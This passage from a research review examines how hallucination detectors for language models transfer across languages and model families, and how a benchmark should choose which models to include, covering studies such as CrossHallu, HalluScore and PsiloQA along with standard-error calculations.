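However, Rykov and colleagues took their answering models from Mu-SHROOM, so Mu-SHROOM tests their detector on new questions and human labels but largely familiar models. On HalluEntity, a set of biographies by ChatGPT, the PsiloQA detector led by only 0.31 to 0.28, and on FAVA-Bench, another English benchmark, the two detectors tied at 0.14. The PsiloQA detector had a clearer lead on both in average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks characters without a threshold. Its training set was also larger, so shared models are only one possible reason for its big gain on Mu-SHROOM.

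The comparison between languages has a similar problem. A single mmBERT detector trained on all 14 languages beat the single-language detectors in 13 languages on PsiloQA and 12 on Mu-SHROOM. For German on Mu-SHROOM, IoU rose from 0.38 to 0.64. Rykov and colleagues attribute the gains to transfer between languages. But the German detector was trained on fewer than 1,500 answers from one model, while the combined detector had tens of thousands more answers from 23 other models. The additional answers or the wider range of models could have helped as much as the additional languages.

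Labeling all of PsiloQA with GPT-4o cost about $535, or less than one cent per answer. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for RAGTruth's question answering cost about $3,000, or 50 cents per answer. They describe PsiloQA as 17 times cheaper, which matches a comparison of that $3,000 with the total cost of PsiloQA's English part alone.

### CrossHallu: one model, two languages

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested the same models in English and Arabic. Two were Arabic-centered (Allam 7B and Silma 9B) and four were multilingual (Phi-4-mini, Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Aya 8B). Each model answered 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in a checked Arabic translation. Each also answered the 827 Arabic questions in *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), which cover Arab culture, religion and history more than TruthfulQA does. GPT-4o labeled the answers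 and agreed with a bilingual annotator on 91% of a sample of 180.

The detector is a small neural network. Its inputs describe how much the language model's internal states and attention change from layer to layer, and how confident the language model is in each token. The researchers trained a new detector for each language model, so these tests do not involve the transfer between model families that CHORD attempts.

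The table gives AUROCs. "English" and "Arabic" are the two versions of TruthfulQA.

| Trained on → tested on | Allam | Silma | Phi-4-mini | Ministral | Qwen2.5 | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| HalluScore → HalluScore | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| English → Arabic | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
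| Arabic → English | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Arabic → HalluScore | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| HalluScore → Arabic | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| English → HalluScore | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HalluScore → English | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

When only the language changes, the AUROC averages 0.49 for the two Arabic-centered models and 0.66 for the other four. Alansari and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training data. Multilingual models learn from a broader mix of languages, so they may represent English and Arabic answers similarly, while a model trained heavily on Arabic may represent them less similarly. In plots of the detector's inputs, English and Arabic answers overlapped more for Phi-4-mini and Aya than for Allam and Silma.

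The individual results only partly fit this explanation. Silma fits best, because its detector transfers from HalluScore to Arabic TruthfulQA (0.74) but fails between languages. Allam's detector also does badly when only the dataset changes (0.55 and 0.44), so language can't be its only problem. Aya is multilingual, yet a detector trained on its Arabic answers scores 0.57 in English, compared with 0.83 for one trained in English, which is as large a loss as Silma's.

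Silma is also Google's Gemma 2 9B with further training for Arabic. Testing the original Gemma 2 would show whether this training caused the poor transfer, but Gemma 2 was not among the six models.

Small test sets make some of these differences uncertain. With 193 TruthfulQA test questions, an AUROC near 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.08. The published F1 scores imply that only nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 answers in the HalluScore test set were free of hallucinations. Its AUROC there could be off by nearly 0.2, so the gain from training on TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore (0.57 to 0.72) may be due to chance.

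### Hallucination rates in Arabic

CrossHallu does not report hallucination rates, but some can be worked out from its F1 scores. If a detector flags every answer, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the hallucination rate r, so

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), which gives r = F1 / (2 − F1)

Some of the detectors apparently labeled every answer as hallucinated, since their F1 was identical in all six training runs. The F1 of such a detector depends only on the hallucination rate, so the rate can be calculated from it. For Phi-4-mini in English, an F1 of 0.790 gives a hallucination rate of 65%.

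| Model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 65% | 77% |
| Aya | 66% | 77% |
| Silma | 63% | 65% |

Hallucination rates are calculated over all 193 test questions, with abstentions counted as correct. Phi-4-mini and Aya hallucinated more in Arabic, while Silma's rate hardly changed. Three models are too few to show that Arabic training kept Silma's rate steady, but language can clearly affect models differently.

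HalluScore gives a wider comparison within Arabic. Alansari and Luqman had people label the answers of 17 models, nine of them open-weight. One question, about when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, rests on a false premise. Abstaining does not count as a hallucination. The table shows the share of questions with a factual hallucination.

| Model | All questions | Arab cultural questions |
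|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Fanar 9B | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Jais 6.7B | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| Noon 7B | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 80B | 61.4% | 77.6% |

The eight closed models ranged from 25.2% for GPT-5 to 80.1% for OpenAI's o3.

The Arabic models, in the first four rows, have the highest rates among the open-weight models, but they are also by far the smallest. The comparison includes no multilingual model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it can't show whether specializing in Arabic helps or hurts. On cultural questions, Allam did better than Qwen3 235B, a model more than 30 times its size.

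Alansari and Luqman chose their questions in a way that raises the hallucination rates. They first tried 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and dropped those on which two or fewer models hallucinated, along with some others, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more in the style of the questions that had caused hallucinations. This also favors a model with unusual errors, since a question that only it got wrong would have been dropped.

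Models from the same family tended to hallucinate on the same questions. The two Qwen3 models both hallucinated on 69.8% of the questions where at least one of them did, compared with about 43% expected if their errors were independent. For Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, the figure was 61.6%, compared with about 21% expected. Part of this overlap occurs because some questions are hard for every model.

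### Danish, German and Icelandic

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested the same five models on questions in four languages. The questions come from *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025), which covers 306 languages. Each correct answer appears word for word in a supplied Wikipedia article. The table shows the share of the models' answers in which a detector flagged at least one token.

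| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

All five models answered in every language, so the rise from English to Icelandic is not due to testing different models. It might be due to the detectors, since Thoresen and Smart trained a separate one for each language, using false answers that GPT-5-mini wrote on request. They warn that the detectors may raise more false alarms in languages with less training data. For example, if the Icelandic detector caught 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 15% of clean ones, a true rate of 5% would be measured as 18%.

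The Danish and German detectors each classified about 90% of tokens correctly when tested on errors induced in GPT-5-mini, yet every model had a higher hallucination rate in Danish than in German. The detectors' similar accuracy makes a real difference between the two languages more plausible, although they may be less accurate on the models' own errors. Thoresen and Smart published no accuracy figure for Icelandic.

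Comparisons within a language are safer because the questions and the detector stay the same. Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B are within two points of each other in all four languages. But the gap between the two Qwen3 sizes grows from 5 points in English to 40 in Danish, so testing only in English would greatly understate the effect of size.

### A design that separates language, model and training data

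Each of these studies leaves at least one of the three tied to another or untested:

| Study | Language and answering model | Detector's training data |
|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | Mostly change together | Changes in language, model and amount together |
| CrossHallu | Every model answers in both languages | Always from the tested model |
| HalluScore | 17 models in one language | No detector |
| Thoresen and Smart | Every model answers in all four languages | Changes with the language |

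A small crossed experiment could separate them. Four models of similar size, such as Silma 9B, Gemma 2 9B, Allam 7B and Ministral 8B, would each answer the same 500 questions in English and Arabic. Half the questions should be written first in English and half in Arabic, so that translation doesn't favor either language. Bilingual annotators would label each of the 4,000 answers as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. At the 50 cents per answer estimated for RAGTruth, this would cost about $2,000.

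Comparing each model's hallucination rates across languages would show how language affects that model. If Silma's rate rose less from English to Arabic than Gemma 2's did, Silma's extra training would be the likely cause, since the two models share a base.

For the detectors, researchers would use the answers to 300 of the questions for training and the other 200 for testing. They would train one probe on each of the eight combinations of model and language, always using the same separate model to read the text. Testing every probe on all eight combinations gives 64 scores:

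| What the training and test answers share | Scores | What a lower average would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Model and language | 8 | (baseline) |
| Model only | 8 | Loss from changing the language |
| Language only | 24 | Loss from changing the model |
| Neither | 24 | Loss from changing both |

Researchers should compare each score with the baseline for the same test answers, because some models' errors are harder to detect than others'. A single AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.06, so the averages are more informative than individual scores. If changing both the language and the model lowers the score by about the sum of the two separate losses, researchers could test new languages and new models separately. If the loss is much larger, they would also need to test the combinations.

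## Which models a benchmark should include, and how many

The table compares nine of the studies described so far by the models they used and the results they published.

| Study | Models | Families | Largest family's share of models | Source of labels | Results by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 6 | 3 | Llama, 50% | People | Rates, but not detector scores |
| FaithBench | 10 | 8 | GPT and Llama, 20% each | People | Rates, but not detector scores |
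| RIKER | 35 | 6 | Qwen, 46% | Answer key | Rates |
| AA-Omniscience | 36 at launch | More than 10 by December 2026 | Changes with each update | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an answer key | Rates |
| OpenHalDet | 5 | 2 | Llama, 60% | GPT-4o-mini | Detector scores |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 37 | 5 | OPT and Llama (both Meta's), 58% of the 31 named models | Existing labels and automatic metrics | Mostly by size and training |
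| Obeso and colleagues | 5 | 4 | Llama, 40% | Claude 4 Sonnet | Rates and detector scores |
| CHORD | 8 | 3 | Llama and Qwen, 38% each | GPT-4o | Detector scores |
| PsiloQA | 24 | Up to 18 | About 13% | GPT-4o | Error counts, but not detector scores |

All nine studies include Llama or a model derived from it, but only RIKER and AA-Omniscience include DeepSeek or GLM. The three studies that publish detector scores for each model cover just four families between them: Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Only RAGTruth and FaithBench had people label the answers, and their newest models date from 2024.

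### Why families count for more than models

Suppose a detector's AUROC on a model is an overall average, plus a deviation that all models in the family share, plus a deviation specific to the model. Call the standard deviations of these two deviations σ_F and σ_M. If a benchmark tests n models and a share w_f of them comes from family f, the standard error of its average score is

SE = √(σ_F² × Σ w_f² + σ_M² / n)

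Adding models shrinks the second term, but the first shrinks only if the models are spread more evenly over more families. Σ w_f² is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, with three Llama and two Qwen models, and 0.20 with five models from five families.

The next table applies the formula to two sets of illustrative inputs, one where scores vary more between families than within them, and one where they vary more within families.

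| Models tested | SE if σ_F = 0.05 and σ_M = 0.02 | SE if σ_F = 0.02 and σ_M = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Llama, 2 Qwen | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| 30 Llama, 20 Qwen | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| 5 models from 5 families | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 10 models from 10 families | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Adding 45 more Llama and Qwen models is almost useless if families differ a lot. It helps a great deal if they differ little, in which case replacing some of the original five with models from new families hardly matters.

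Li and colleagues' question-answering scores suggest that variation between model families can be larger or smaller than variation within them, depending on the detection method. For the version of SelfCheckGPT that compares answers by similarity of meaning, the standard deviation is about 0.08 between families and 0.01 within them. For SAPLMA, it is about 0.04 within families, with no detectable difference between families. These estimates are very rough because they come from only two Llama and two Qwen models.

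A benchmark also needs several families to estimate σ_F, the spread of family scores. Someone applying a detector to a new family needs this estimate, as well as the average, to judge how far the detector's score might fall below that average. If the scores are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.05 from two families has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 1.6, which is wider than the AUROC scale. The interval narrows to 0.03 to 0.14 with five families and 0.03 to 0.09 with ten. Most of the gain in precision comes from the first ten or so families.

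### Families that make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that families are independent, which is doubtful because developers train on much of the same web text, and some train on the outputs of other developers' models. Others start from a rival's weights, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. That model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026 (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama.

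*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which have more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, since certain wrong options are more tempting than others.

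A shared developer raised agreement on the Hugging Face questions by about 7 points, and a shared base architecture raised it by about 8. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even when from different developers. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5 points, while a shared developer raised it by only 2. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

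Ten leading families may therefore be less varied than they appear. A weaker model, or one trained mainly on another language, could add more variety than an eleventh general-purpose model from a large developer. This evidence is indirect, however, because a detector can work better on one model than on another even when both give the same wrong answers on a multiple-choice test.

If the families' deviations have an average correlation of r, Σ w_f² in the formula becomes Σ w_f² + r(1 − Σ w_f²). With r = 0.3 and the first set of inputs, the standard error for five families rises from 0.024 to 0.034, and adding more families cannot bring it below 0.027. This correction applies when the tested families resemble one another more than they resemble the models on which people will use the detector, because a deviation that every model shares is already part of the average.

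### What the average should represent

A benchmark's developers have at least three reasonable targets, and each calls for different models:

| Target | Models to include | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Models as people use them | The most used families | Average weighted by use |
| Models as they exist | One model from each of many families | Unweighted average and spread |
| The worst case | As many dissimilar families as possible | Lowest score, confirmed on new answers |

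If a benchmark aims to estimate hallucination rates for the models people use, and the families it tests account for nearly all use, the σ_F term mostly disappears, because those families are no longer a sample from a larger group. But different ways of measuring use give different lists of families to include.

From the start of 2026 to mid-August, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives a figure of more than 3 billion, but that figure comes from Alibaba and isn't comparable because it includes other platforms.

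*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that the articles' researchers had used themselves. Among 29,000 papers from the first half of 2026 that used several model families, Qwen appeared in 62%, Llama in 41%, DeepSeek in 26%, Gemma in 15%, Mistral in 12% and Kimi in 5%. The preference for Qwen and Llama therefore extends beyond hallucination research.

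Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, is distributed very differently. Lambert and Brand found that, among the ten open models that processed the most tokens there in January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% of the tokens, Xiaomi had 27%, and Meta had none. Liu (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that two DeepSeek models handled about 80 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16–22 November. GLM and Tencent models came next, with 12 and 10 trillion. None of the nine studies gives a detector score for any of these four developers' own model families.

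All these measures have gaps. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people adds one download. OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own APIs, private installations and consumer apps. Results can also depend on the unit of measurement. Business Standard (2026) cites Mozilla data in which open models lead on OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests.

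The choice of measure also affects which model sizes a benchmark would favor. Lambert and Brand found that models below 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. Qwen has the largest share of those downloads, while DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters. Weighting by downloads would produce a benchmark of mostly small Qwen models, while weighting by traffic would favor large DeepSeek models.

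The weight given to each model family can change which detector looks best. The next table shows OpenHalDet's question-answering scores, averaged over the two smaller Llama models and over the two Qwen models, then combined using three different weightings of the two families.

| Weights | Qwen's share | PRISM | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.752 | 0.727 |
| All downloads to March 2026 | 66% | 0.742 | 0.736 |
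| Downloads in 2026 only | 90% | 0.729 | 0.748 |

PRISM leads if every model family gets equal weight, but self-evaluation leads if families are weighted by 2026 downloads. The exact weighting at which the lead changes is uncertain because the Qwen3-8B average includes the very small HotpotQA test set. These scores can't be weighted to give an average for OpenRouter's traffic because the benchmark has no score for DeepSeek.

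For finding a detector's worst case, the number of families matters more than their popularity. Suppose a detector fails on one family in five. Two families chosen at random would include a failure 36% of the time, five families 67%, ten 89%, and 14 just over 95%. The lowest of many scores also tends to be too low by chance, so researchers should collect new answers from the worst family before concluding that the detector fails on it.

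### The case against wide coverage

With a fixed labeling budget, including more families means labeling fewer answers from each. The table shows two ways to spend 2,000 labels. It assumes that the true AUROC is about 0.80, that half the answers are hallucinated, that each model gets its own prompts, and that σ_F = 0.05 and σ_M = 0.02.

| Design | Answers per model | Margin of error for one model | SE of the average |
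|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Llama, 2 Qwen | 400 | ±0.04 | 0.038 |
| 20 models from 20 families | 100 | ±0.09 | 0.016 |

Spreading the labels over 20 models cuts the error in the average by more than half, because the noise from having few answers per model largely cancels out. But each model's own score becomes too imprecise to rank families. A hundred answers are enough to tell that a detector has fallen from 0.85 to chance on a new family, but not that it has slipped to 0.80.

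Labeling 2,000 answers would cost about $1,000 at the 50 cents per answer estimated for RAGTruth. Running the models can be a bigger obstacle, especially for DeepSeek and Kimi, whose main models are very large.

Another objection is that models go out of date, so labels for a dozen families may soon describe models that nobody uses. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by that August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27% a month after its release in December 2025, too late for any list drawn up that autumn. But some old models are still downloaded widely. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B was the most downloaded model between 7 and 9 billion parameters, with 152 million downloads, and Llama 2 7B was in the top ten. Wide coverage does not stop a benchmark from going out of date, but making new families easy to add reduces the problem.

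The best argument for a short list is that a common backbone makes detectors easier to compare with one another and with published results. But the ranking of detectors can change between families. PRISM beats self-evaluation by an average of 8 points on the two smaller Llama models and trails it by 3 on the two Qwen models. Testing on one family would be enough to rank detectors if changing the family moved all their scores by the same amount. Since it doesn't always do so, a common backbone is a good place to start a comparison, but the ranking needs checking on other families.

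### Designs that keep the cost down

A benchmark can combine a common set of models with wide coverage by having two parts. The first would contain thousands of labeled answers from each of two or three familiar models, for training and closely comparing detectors. The second would contain a small sample from each new family, perhaps 100 to 200 answers, for finding large failures. If a detector does badly on one of these samples, researchers can label more answers from that family. Giving each model some prompts of its own, along with a shared set, would prevent one unlucky selection from distorting every score.

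An automatic judge can label more answers from each family if people check some of them, but one check for all families isn't enough. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it counted shared errors as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models. They recommend calibrating the error rates separately for each pair of judge and model. With 100 human labels per family, researchers could at least see whether the judge is much more lenient toward one family than another.

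Storing the detectors' inputs would reduce the computing needed. Li and colleagues save each response with its sampled alternatives, token probabilities and internal states, so that a detector can run later without the model. If one well-equipped laboratory did this for DeepSeek or Kimi and published the files, others could test detectors on those families without their own server. Laboratories that have only the text can still test black-box detectors, or a probe on a smaller model that reads the text.

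In a leave-one-family-out test like CHORD's, researchers should group models by ancestry instead of by name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, should stay out of the training data when either Qwen or DeepSeek is the test family. Many Hugging Face pages list the parent model in a tag, which Lambert and Brand used to trace derivatives. The tag would not show whether a developer had trained on another model's outputs. Newly released families make the cleanest test because nobody could have tuned the detector on them. Researchers could score existing detectors on each new family before adding its answers to the training data.

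A benchmark with room for ten families might keep Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for comparison with earlier work. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi would add heavily used or leading models that detector tests have mostly left out, and Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss would add families with models small enough for most laboratories to run. The last two places could go to models with unusual training, such as Olmo, whose training data is public, and the Arabic-centered Allam. Including a second size from three of the families would bring the total to 13 models and make it possible to estimate σ_M. If each family counts equally, the standard error with the first set of inputs is 0.017, less than half the standard error with three Llama and two Qwen models.

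The developers would not have to choose a single target if they published each detector's score on every model, along with the number of hallucinated and correct answers behind it. A company that runs only GLM could look up the scores for that model, while a researcher interested in general performance could weight all the families equally. If patterns of use changed, readers could reweight the same scores.
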